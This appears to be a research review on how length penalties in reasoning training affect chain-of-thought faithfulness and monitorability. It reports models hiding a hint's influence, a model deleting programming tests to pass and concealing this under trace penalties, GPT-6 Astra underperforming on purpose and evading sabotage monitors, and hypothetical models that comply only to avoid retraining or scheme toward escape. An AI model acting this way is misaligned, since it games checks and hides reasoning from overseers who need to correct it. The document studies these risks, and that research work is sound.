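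Models can also reason in the answer when a user switches the trace off. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six widely used models and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before the final answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators agreed with its judgements 98.8% of the time on average. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote an inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Written reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions.

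### Steps that move into the network

Internalisation is harder to observe because it leaves no text behind. Experiments with supervised training show that it can happen. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out every step of a calculation and then took the steps away a few tokens at a time. For 12 × 34, the written working is 48 + 360. The model learns to produce all of it, then all but the first token, then all but the first two, until only the answer is left. At each stage, training minimises

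$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z_1$ to $z_m$ are the tokens of the working, $y$ is the answer and $s$ is the number of tokens removed so far. The model has to produce the rest of the working, and eventually the answer, without having written the part that is gone.

| Task and model | Trained without steps | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
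|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 9-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. The written steps for a 9-digit multiplication take 246 tokens, and after training the model needed none of them. A copy trained on questions and answers alone got every such problem wrong. Gradually removing the written steps must therefore have taught the model to do internally something it had previously done only in writing.

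The method worked less well on word problems. Mistral 7B recovered 13 of the 30 points that separate a model trained without steps from one that writes them out, and Phi-3 recovered only 3 of 46. This is probably because a network can compute the products of individual digits in parallel, whereas a step in a word problem often needs the result of the one before. The method also had limits on multiplication. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the working internally, but when it wrote out part of the working, it still got over 70% right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out everything.

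When a model fails to internalise its reasoning, the cause may be the training method rather than the number of layers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a model to imitate the hidden states of another model that wrote out its steps. With this method, GPT-2 Medium went from 2% to 96% on 5-digit multiplication. GPT-2 Small, with half as many layers, reached only 10%, and the paper suggested that it might have too few layers for the intermediate calculations. Training that gradually removed the written steps later brought the same small model to 95%.

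A length penalty could in principle have a similar effect. If a rollout happens to skip a written step and still reaches the right answer, it gets a higher reward than one that includes the step, so training reinforces whatever computation in the network let it succeed without the step. Over many repetitions, this would resemble gradual removal.

A short run with a length penalty is much more likely to remove text the model didn't need than to teach the network new calculations. Deng and colleagues trained a model to multiply without written working by using about 808,000 problems and removing eight tokens of working on each pass through them. Eliminating the 148 tokens of working for a 7-digit multiplication therefore took roughly 15 million training examples. Removing 16 tokens per pass gave worse results, as did removing the working from the end instead of the beginning. Arora and Zanette's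 training used only 25,600 rollouts and cut responses by hundreds or thousands of tokens. Each rollout also supplied only a single score, whereas supervised training corrects the prediction of every remaining token.

In larger models, it is harder to tell whether a shorter trace means that training has internalised the reasoning, because these models can already do many steps without writing them down. If a model could always multiply 17 by 24 internally, a penalty that stops it from writing 408 only removes a redundant step. This may explain GPT-6 Astra's brief traces, but we can't tell from the finished model whether training internalised those steps or the network could always do them internally.

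### A test with the trace suppressed

No study appears to have measured how accurate a model is without a trace both before and after length-penalised training. To do so, researchers would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same questions for the same number of steps, one with a length penalty and one without. They would then suppress the trace and score the original checkpoint and both copies. The unpenalised copy is necessary because ordinary reinforcement learning may also improve a model's direct answers, for instance by teaching it more mathematics.

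Suppose the checkpoint gets 30% of the questions right without a trace, the unpenalised copy 33% and the penalised copy 41%. The penalty would then account for 8 points. If both copies scored 33%, and the penalised copy was as accurate with short traces as the other was with long ones, deletion would be the better explanation. With 500 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so AIME's 30 problems would be far too few.

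Zhang and colleagues made the first half of this measurement, before training. They closed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace at the first token, and its accuracy fell by 9 points on GSM8K, 13 on MATH500 and 15 on AIME 2024. Its responses still averaged 280, 658 and 2,190 tokens on the three tests, so these scores measure its accuracy without a trace but not without written reasoning.

The test therefore has to restrict the answer as well. Otherwise an improvement could come from better reasoning written out in the answer, as it did when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with an empty trace. Telling the model to give only its answer isn't enough. When Lei and colleagues strictly instructed the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled to do this, only about 40% of the responses to open-ended questions contained only an answer. Average accuracy fell by about 15 points, and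 since most responses still included other text, full compliance would probably have lowered it further. A stricter approach is to write the opening of the answer for the model, up to the point where the result belongs, and accept only the next few tokens.

Multiple-choice questions would make short answers easier to get, but they also allow shortcuts, such as picking the option with the right last digit. Open-ended problems with a controlled number of dependent steps would be better. If the penalised copy has internalised steps, it should do better than the other copy on problems with several of them. If that advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the numbers to defeat a shortcut, it would suggest that the penalised copy had been using the shortcut instead of working through the steps internally.

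Practice could also skew the results. The penalised copy was trained to write short responses, so it may do better when it has to answer at once, even if its network computes nothing new. Researchers could reduce this advantage by briefly fine-tuning both copies to give bare answers to very easy questions before the test. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since training runs like Arora and Zanette's take less than a day.

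## Does a shorter trace still show what drove the answer?

A length penalty rewards a model for leaving text out, and some of that text may give the reason for an answer. Suppose a user's message suggests that the answer is D, and the model goes along with it. If training has removed the sentence that mentions the suggestion, a reader will see an argument for D and miss the user's influence. Researchers have tested for such losses mainly by adding an influence to the question and checking whether the trace mentions it.

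### The hint test

The researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model picks B without the hint and D with it, the hint probably changed the answer. They collect all such switches and count the traces that admit the hint's influence:

$$\text{faithfulness} = P(\text{trace admits the hint} \mid a_{\text{plain}} \neq h,\; a_{\text{hinted}} = h)$$

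Here $h$ is the option the hint points to, and $a_{\text{plain}}$ and $a_{\text{hinted}}$ are the model's answers without and with the hint. Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and later studies adapted it. Its main advantage is that the researchers know what drove the answer, because they inserted the hint themselves.

They know this only on average, because a model can also switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose a hint changes the answer to 100 questions, and the model switches to the hinted option on 20 others because sampling gave a different answer the second time. A model that discloses the hint's influence in only those 100 cases would score 83% instead of 100%. If training made its answers less stable and the chance switches doubled to 40, the score would drop to 71%, although the model still disclosed every real influence.

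### Fewer traces mention the hint

Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 MMLU questions, using the 7-billion-parameter models they had trained with different strengths of length penalty, $\alpha$. A program counted a trace as faithful if it contained a term such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

| Model | Switched answers whose trace mentions the hint |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 62.2% |
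| α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

They conclude that more compression generally makes models less faithful, though the compressed models remain much more faithful than the model that never learned to reason at length. Scores drop a lot from the original model but don't keep falling as the penalty grows. The model trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 writes much shorter traces than the one trained at 0.1 and mentions the hint slightly more often. The comparison doesn't include a copy trained with $\alpha$ at zero, so the extra maths training may account for some of the drop.

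A keyword search can miss traces that acknowledge the hint's influence and count traces in which the model denies it. It may miss a trace that refers to "the expert" instead of "the professor", and a short trace has less room for any particular word. It also counts a trace in which the model mentions the professor, insists that it is reasoning independently, and then gives the professor's answer anyway.

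According to NeuronFeed's summary of another study, compressed traces from two Qwen3 models mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, though the hints swayed the answers nearly as much as before.

### More traces say that the answer depends on it

The researchers who gave Qwen3-4B the spelling and refactoring tests reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. They trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty but had a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, judge the traces instead of using the keyword search. A trace counted as faithful only if it used the hint as evidence or justification for the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger and as training went on, both in Qwen3-4B and in Nemotron-Nano-8B, an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters.

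The Qwen3-4B team also applied its judge to the models Arora and Zanette trained. Faithfulness again rose as the penalty increased, across hint types.

A fall in mentions and a rise in admitted dependence can occur in the same model. These invented figures for 100 switched answers show how:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trace relies on the hint | 20 | 35 |
| Trace mentions the hint but dismisses it | 42 | 15 |
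| Trace doesn't mention the hint | 38 | 50 |
| Score by keyword | 62% | 50% |
| Score by the stricter judge | 20% | 35% |

In this example, training mostly removed traces that misstated the hint's role. The stricter score is closer to what faithfulness means, because a trace that dismisses the hint gives the wrong reason for the answer. But the number of traces with no sign of the hint also rose, from 38 to 50, so a reader checking for outside influence would detect it less often. Both scores are needed to show both changes.

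The rates also depend on the hint's position, and were quite different when it came at the start, in the middle or at the end of the prompt. When the Qwen3-4B team counted mentions, it reproduced Arora and Zanette's scores within the 95% confidence interval for all but one model, but only after trying several positions. For its main tests the team put the hint in the middle, which is common in earlier work and changed the most answers. The reported fall and the reported rise therefore come from tests that differ in hint position as well as in measure, so the stricter judge may not explain the whole disagreement.

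After a model switched its answer, the team also asked it, with the trace still in view, whether the hint had been a significant input. Because some models tend to answer yes to everything, the team separately asked the model to confirm that it had not relied on the hint. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to report using it. This was still true when the penalised model was given the original model's traces instead of its own, so the difference didn't come only from what the traces contained.

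### Traces of the same length

One possible explanation for the rise is that short traces were already the more faithful ones, and the penalty simply made the model write more of them. The Qwen3-4B team tested this by sorting the traces of switched answers by length and computing a faithfulness rate for each range of lengths $\ell$. It then calculated how faithful the trained model would be if it had its new mix of lengths but the original model's rate at each length:

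$$F_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{\ell} p_{\text{trained}}(\ell)\, f_{\text{original}}(\ell)$$

Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of its short traces and 40% of its long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, for an average of 50%. After training, 90% of its traces are short. The change in length alone would raise the average to 58%. If the trained model scores 70%, then 8 of the 20 points come from the new mix of lengths and the other 12 come from something else.

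For the strongest penalty, about 59% of the rise remained when traces of the same length were compared, so training must have changed what the model wrote as well as how much. However, the comparison doesn't match the questions. A 500-token trace may be unusually short for the original model but ordinary for the penalised one, so the two sets of traces may come from different kinds of question.

The team looked for the cause but didn't find a convincing one. It tried to isolate a direction in the network's hidden states that corresponded to faithfulness, but pushing the model along that direction could only make traces more faithful, not less. It also found that, among the original model's responses of similar length, those with more uses of "wait" were more often faithful. The team speculates that the model goes back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it decides between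 them by citing the hint.

A less welcome possibility is that the penalised model relied on hints more openly because it did less work of its own. Citing a professor takes little work, and the same kind of training led Qwen3-4B to use a method that took less work in the spelling test. The trace would then reflect what drove the answer more faithfully, but the model would have a worse reason for its answer. Comparing how often hints changed each model's answers would help to test this.

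These experiments used only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and the shortest responses were still about 15% of their original length. Further shortening damaged the model's abilities. Qwen3-4B's faithfulness peaked in roughly the same range of lengths at each penalty strength, so traces shortened below that range might become less faithful again. Faithfulness must eventually fall as traces shorten, since an empty trace can't show what drove the answer.

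### What OpenAI measured

A person overseeing a model usually wants to know about more than planted hints, for instance whether the model cheated on a test or which steps it took to solve a problem. Monitorability covers all of these. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, spread over 24 test environments, in which a second model acts as the monitor and tries to predict some property of the first model's behaviour. They are of three kinds:

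- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input, as a hint does, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

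In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, although one test of reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) gave very low scores.

Monitorability also rose when OpenAI raised reasoning effort, a setting that makes the same model write more. In Anthropic's hint tests, shorter traces were more often faithful, but those tests compared traces written at the same setting. There, a trace may be long because the model has trouble justifying an answer it took from the hint.

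Changing the effort setting doesn't change the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what happens when training makes a model brief. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length as one way reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability, because such limits give a model an incentive to reason less. It also suggests that a model might learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, or that noise in the training updates could make its traces drift.

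OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its own large reinforcement learning runs to see whether it fell. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is reassuring about those two runs, but testing the effect of length penalties would require a matching run with a different reward on length. OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could still harm monitorability.

Network size may matter too, since a larger model can do more work per token without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models on the same reinforcement learning tasks, with pretraining compute that spanned a factor of 100, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute, or the small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". The size of this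 tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was clearly off the trend.

A follow-up question can recover some of the information missing from a trace. OpenAI asked its models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, while the original trace and answer were still in context. This improved monitorability, most of all at low reasoning effort. Reading the trace that the model wrote before its follow-up answer helped the monitor more than reading that answer alone, which suggests that the traces contain more of the relevant information than the answers given to users. Follow-up questions may thus partly make up for a short trace, and they require extra computation only for the responses that someone wants to inspect. OpenAI tried only a few forms of question and calls the results preliminary.

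### Training models to write less

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied OpenAI's intervention test to models trained to limit the length of their reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) on 2,223 competition maths problems in three ways, with ThinkPrune's length cap, L1's token budgets and the length reward from Kimi k1.5.

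They then ran two tests with planted information that could influence the answer. In one, the model helped a user with a decision after seeing information that revealed the user's preference. In the other, it answered medical exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong option. A monitor read only the trace and judged whether the planted information had influenced the answer.

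Their score allows for the fact that some cued answers would have occurred anyway. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of the cued answer with and without the cue, the cue must account for at least a share

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the cued answers. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of them, the score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{r}\right)\sqrt{n_0\, n_1},$$

where $n_0$ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there was no cue, and $n_1$ is the same share when there was a cue but the model gave another answer. Suppose a model picks the cued option 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. At least two thirds of the cued answers are then due to the cue. If the monitor flags half of them, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.75 × 0.85, or about 0.64. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing.

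Sycophancy stayed visible even in traces up to 70% shorter, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. The shortest traces still opened by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to the user's views. One sentence is enough to reveal this kind of influence, so the evidence may survive cuts that would remove a long argument.

On the medical questions, most trained models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a 512-token budget, which lost more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The traces stopped showing the cue's influence in two ways. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, for instance by saying that colleagues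 "correctly identify" the option. The share of such traces rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would detect the loss in Qwen3-8B but miss much of the loss in Qwen3-4B, because those traces still mention the colleagues.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the losses correlated with how much a trace had shrunk relative to the original model's traces (0.68), and that absolute length predicted them poorly. Olmo3-7B under the tightest L1 budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. This comparison is loose because both the model and the training method differ. Comparing the three L1 budgets is more informative because they are different instructions to the same trained model. Qwen3-4B lost little with a budget of 3,000 tokens and more with 1,000 or 512, so much of the loss must have come from asking for a very short trace.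 This agrees with OpenAI's finding on reasoning effort.

Some models also followed the medical cues more often after training. A claim about what doctors most frequently diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's probability of giving the cued answer by 0.25 before training and by 0.39 after training with the reward from Kimi k1.5. A monitor that caught the same share of influenced answers would therefore miss more of them.

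### Predicting the model's other answers

A trace can also help a reader predict what the model would do in a similar case. If a model decides that a patient probably has diabetes and its trace names blood glucose as the main reason, the reader should be able to guess its answer for a patient with different glucose. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, most of them predictions about people from short descriptions. Three other language models saw one question and the model's answer to it, then predicted its answer to a related question, with and without the trace. The measure of faithfulness is how much of the possible improvement the trace delivers:

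$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{trace}} - a_{\text{none}}}{1 - a_{\text{none}}}$$

For the original Olmo3-7B, the trace raised the accuracy of these predictions from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible 35.8-point gain. After L1 training, the trace gave only 20% to 22% of the possible gain, whichever of the three budgets the prompt set. Longer traces didn't restore the rest, so the loss came from the training and not from the length of the particular trace.

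The gain fell clearly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently when asked the same question several times. In the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of its responses for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably. The gain on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

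This failure differs from concealing a hint, because no wording of the trace could make random answers predictable. It matters to anyone who reads a trace to learn what a model will do next. The traces also conveyed somewhat less after training. When the change between two questions altered the model's answer, reading the trace made the predictions slightly worse even before training. After training, it made them worse by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations.

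The study did not train any model on the same maths problems without length pressure, so part of the inconsistency could come from the training itself. ThinkPrune offers a partial check, because it used the same problems but penalised only responses that ran past the cap. It changed consistency by little more than a point at most. On Qwen3-8B, at least, shorter traces need not reduce predictability. ThinkPrune shortened them by 42% without reducing the gain, and the Kimi k1.5 reward shortened them by 65% while raising the gain from 30% to 33%.

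### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

In these tests, researchers have deliberately shortened the traces of small models only. The most direct evidence that monitorability has changed in a leading commercial model comes from its developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there.

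In tests that pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

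OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion rest largely on these adversarial tests. But monitorability was also lower than for earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes from the system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. Those evaluations include conditions in which nobody tells the model to hide anything.

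The safety overview gives no cause for the decline and doesn't mention the length of Astra's traces. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, the two models should score about the same when their outputs are equally long, so shorter output can't be the whole explanation. Length pressure during training could still have contributed, since it changed what Qwen3-4B wrote even at a given length, but the overview doesn't show that Astra had such training.

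Astra's design is no better established as a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed because they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They were not necessarily alarmed that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

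## Which training pressures push deliberation out of the trace?

Training tends to remove a passage from the trace when responses without it earn more reward on average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every token costs a small amount $\beta$. The model includes a certain passage of $k$ tokens in some of its rollouts and leaves it out of others. If the rest of the response has the same length either way, the passage pays for itself only when

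$$p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}} > \beta k,$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of a right answer with and without it. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a 200-token passage has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points. At that price, a check that rescues one answer in 25 is worth its tokens, but a check that rescues one in 100 isn't.

When $\beta$ is zero, training does not systematically penalise a passage that makes no difference to the answer, apart from any effects of the length cap, length normalisation or a KL penalty. Such a passage can last through a whole run, especially if it helped early on and became a habit before it stopped helping.

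The inequality leaves out any effect on the rest of the response. A 50-token plan that saves 300 tokens later reduces the total length penalty, even if it never changes the answer. The penalty also applies only to written tokens, so if the network can carry out a step in its layers, the model can benefit from the step without being penalized for it.

This way of weighing a thought against its cost is older than reasoning models. Research on "metareasoning" in the early 1990s defined the value of a computation as the improvement it brings to a decision, minus the time or energy it takes. An agent should stop thinking when no further computation has positive value. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned this into a reward for a trace $z$ of $\ell(z)$ tokens:

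$$R = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the trace raises the log-probability of the known answer $y$ to the question $x$, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Each of five training rounds sampled four traces per question and fine-tuned the model on those with above-average rewards. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote 146 tokens on average, compared with 215 under a similar method that selected traces only for correct answers. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.5% and 61.9% respectively. The gap in trace length between questions the model could answer directly and those it couldn't also widened, as expected if training removes the least useful text first.

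### What 200 extra tokens cost

Few length penalties set a constant price. The table applies the formulas of several methods to a response that gets 200 tokens longer.

| Reward | Cost if the answer is right | Cost if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price, β = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4, standard deviation of 1,000 tokens | About 0.02 near the average length | 0 |
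| Kimi k1.5, shortest and longest responses 2,000 tokens apart | 0.1 | 0.1 in the longer half of the range, 0 in the shorter half |
| ThinkPrune | 0 within the cap, 1 if the answer no longer fits | 0 |
| L1-Exact, with penalty strength α | 200α above the target, −200α below it | The same |

Under the relative rewards of Arora and Zanette and Kimi k1.5, the length penalty per token doubles if training halves the spread of response lengths. A passage that raised the expected reward early in training may therefore lower it later, even though the passage is just as useful.

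L1-Exact rewards extra tokens when a response is shorter than its target, so it gives the model no incentive to drop deliberation from such responses, but it also rewards padding. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, rejects exact length targets because a model can fill the allotted space with repetition.

According to the same report, a fixed penalty on trace length is flawed because length alone doesn't show whether a trace contains the reasoning it needs. A trace may be short because the user's intention was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and a long trace may be repetitive or may contain an inference that the suggestion needs. Under a fixed penalty, the model went through a stage of answering directly with little visible reasoning. As training continued, the penalty removed reasoning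 faster than the model could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. This would happen if the lost inferences added less to the measured reward than the penalty on their tokens subtracted. Training may also have overshot, since an update that makes one passage rarer can make others rarer too.

The length penalty alone doesn't determine how informative the remaining text is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how well a trace predicted the model's other answers. Across 15 combinations of model and method, changes in this measure correlated strongly with changes in the consistency of those answers (0.87) and only weakly with changes in trace length (0.46). The effect also varied by task. On one about bank customers, L1 training raised the predictive value of Qwen3-4B's traces by about 20 points, as its answers had become more consistent.

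### Reasoning about the training itself

The same inequality applies when a model deliberates about its own training. Suppose a model prefers to refuse a certain kind of request, but training rewards complying. In every rollout, it writes 200 tokens in which it recognises that it is in training, reasons that refusing would lead the training to change it, and decides to comply.

Suppose that at first the model complies in 99% of rollouts with the passage and 60% without it. The passage then raises the expected reward by 0.39, far more than the 0.02 penalty for including it. But training also reinforces compliance in the rollouts without the passage. When compliance in those rollouts reaches 90%, the passage adds only 0.09. At 98% it adds 0.01, which is less than the penalty, so from then on the penalty leads training to remove the passage.

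The pressure doesn't fade when compliance becomes reliable, because a length penalty still acts on groups in which every rollout succeeds.

The passage would probably shrink before it disappeared. A 20-token version, little more than "this is training, so I should comply", lowers the reward by 0.002, but the net effect is positive if it raises compliance by more than 0.2 percentage points. Traces might contain a full argument early in training, a stock phrase later, and eventually no mention of training at all.

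If training rewarded only the outcome, the passage of deliberation would not systematically lower the reward at any stage of training, so it could remain in the trace long after compliance had stopped depending on it. A reader would then overestimate how much the passage influenced the answer, but would still learn something about how the habit arose.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends on several assumptions:

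- The model must be able to learn the direct habit. If it has to work out in each case what the scoring program will reward, the passage still supplies something that a fixed habit can't.
- The situations must be alike. If training rewards compliance with some requests and refusal of others, and the model needs the passage to tell them apart, the passage keeps its value.
- Some rollouts must leave the passage out or shorten it, or training has no shorter version to reinforce.
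- The passage must have no other use, such as planning the answer.

Even if all of these hold, an empty trace wouldn't show what happened to the original preference. The model may have lost it and now comply. It may have kept the preference, but without it affecting behaviour in familiar situations. Or the network may still do the same reasoning in its layers, which uses no tokens and so avoids any length penalty.

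Researchers could try to separate these cases by training two copies of such a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and then changing the facts on which the old reasoning relied. For example, they might give both copies convincing evidence that training has ended. If the penalised copy started refusing, something in it would still distinguish training from other situations, even though its trace no longer mentioned training. If it kept complying, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have believed the evidence.

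### What scheming costs a model

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), written before reasoning models existed, considers a related need for extra reasoning. Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to do reasoning that a model without such a plan can skip. It has to work out that good performance serves its goal and check whether the time has come to escape human control. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

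To estimate the first disadvantage, Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to about 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If the model must use ten of them to decide to perform well before starting the task, scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation. Scheming might also have an advantage, because many different goals could motivate a schemer and training could settle on one that is simpler to represent. But he estimates that this would save no more than about 0.0001% of a very large model's parameters. He therefore expects the disadvantage to outweigh the advantage, though he describes the calculation as only a first, hazy attempt.

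Carlsmith also notes that the people most worried about scheming tend to expect it to take little extra reasoning, since an advanced model could easily notice that good performance protects its goals. He finds this plausible for the decision to scheme, but less so for checking whether an escape is safe, which would take hard thinking if developers constantly monitored the model and tried to trap it.

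Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, so it would cause no delay. Evan Hubinger, who has written widely on deceptive models, suggested that the model might remember its decision instead of making it again each time. Carlsmith answered that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a more complicated goal would, so the model may reason less but need more storage.

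His remarks on storage come closest to the argument about compliance. He suggests that the conclusion "do well in training" is easy to store, and that training might then fix it in place and remove the goal that first led to it. Checking for a chance to escape is harder to store because the answer may change.

A length penalty would also affect these two kinds of reasoning differently. Early on, while compliance still depends on a written decision to comply, that decision can gain more reward than its length loses. A written check that always ends in "not yet" adds nothing to the reward, so the penalty makes it a net loss from the start. The exception is a model that would otherwise act at the wrong moment and lose reward, for which the check has some value until the model learns not to act at all. Sabotage usually lowers the reward directly, whatever its length.

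Training may not respond to such small differences. Carlsmith thinks that a difference of 0.1% could easily disappear among other influences, such as when developers happen to stop the training. But a 200-token passage of written reasoning makes up 10% of a 2,000-token trace, a hundred times the 0.1% in his example. At a success rate of 50%, a difference of 0.02 in average reward equals one standard error after about 1,250 rollouts with the passage and 1,250 without. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, so a long run could respond to a difference of that size.

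But a length penalty doesn't discourage scheming if the model schemes without writing its reasoning down. The ten steps in Carlsmith's example would fit easily into the layers of the network he imagines. The looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra would leave still more room for unwritten steps.

Carlsmith's countermeasures include putting models under more time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read. Penalizing tokens is one way to apply time pressure, but it discourages readable planning. The two countermeasures work together only if the model needs the text to plan, or if developers also limit the computation it can do without text.

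Hubinger has other reasons to doubt that developers can make speed matter enough. Larger models have more computation available, so he expects training to favour simple procedures even when they are slow. He adds that in some experiments on model size, the smallest model that fully fits its training data does worst on new data, so choosing models for speed could hurt performance. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that current language models don't fully fit their training data.

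### Penalties on the output that change the trace

A length penalty applies to all text, but other parts of the reward can discourage the model from writing about particular subjects. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model when a monitor finds bad behaviour described in its trace can teach it to misbehave without describing it. In that experiment, the model could pass programming tests by deleting them. It planned the deletion briefly and openly under outcome reward, but under the penalty it wrote a very long trace that looked like an honest attempt before deleting the tests.

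OpenAI therefore proposed that developers penalise only the output and leave the trace alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* argues that this doesn't fully protect the trace. Let $z$ be the trace, $y$ the output, $R(y)$ the reward for the task and $P(y)$ a penalty on the output. The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(y)-P(y)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

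The penalty depends only on the output $y$, but it also multiplies the gradient for the trace. Suppose a model always solves its task by reading the answer from a file, for a reward of 1. The output mentions the file 80% of the time when the trace does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If a mention in the output is penalized by 1, traces that mention the file get an average reward of 0.2 and the others get 0.8. Training therefore makes traces that mention the file rarer.

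The effect can also spread through the weights. The same $\theta$ appears in both gradient terms, so an update that makes the model avoid a subject in its output may make it avoid that subject everywhere, including in the trace. This could happen even if the trace did not influence what the output mentioned.

Each cause has its own remedy. To prevent the spread through shared weights, one model can write the trace and another the output, a method the paper calls "mind and face". To stop training from selecting traces that lead to acceptable outputs, developers can remove the penalty from the trace's part of the gradient:

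$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \big(R(y)-P(y)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The paper's term for this is "reward targeting". In the example, both kinds of trace would earn a reward of 1, so training would not favor either.

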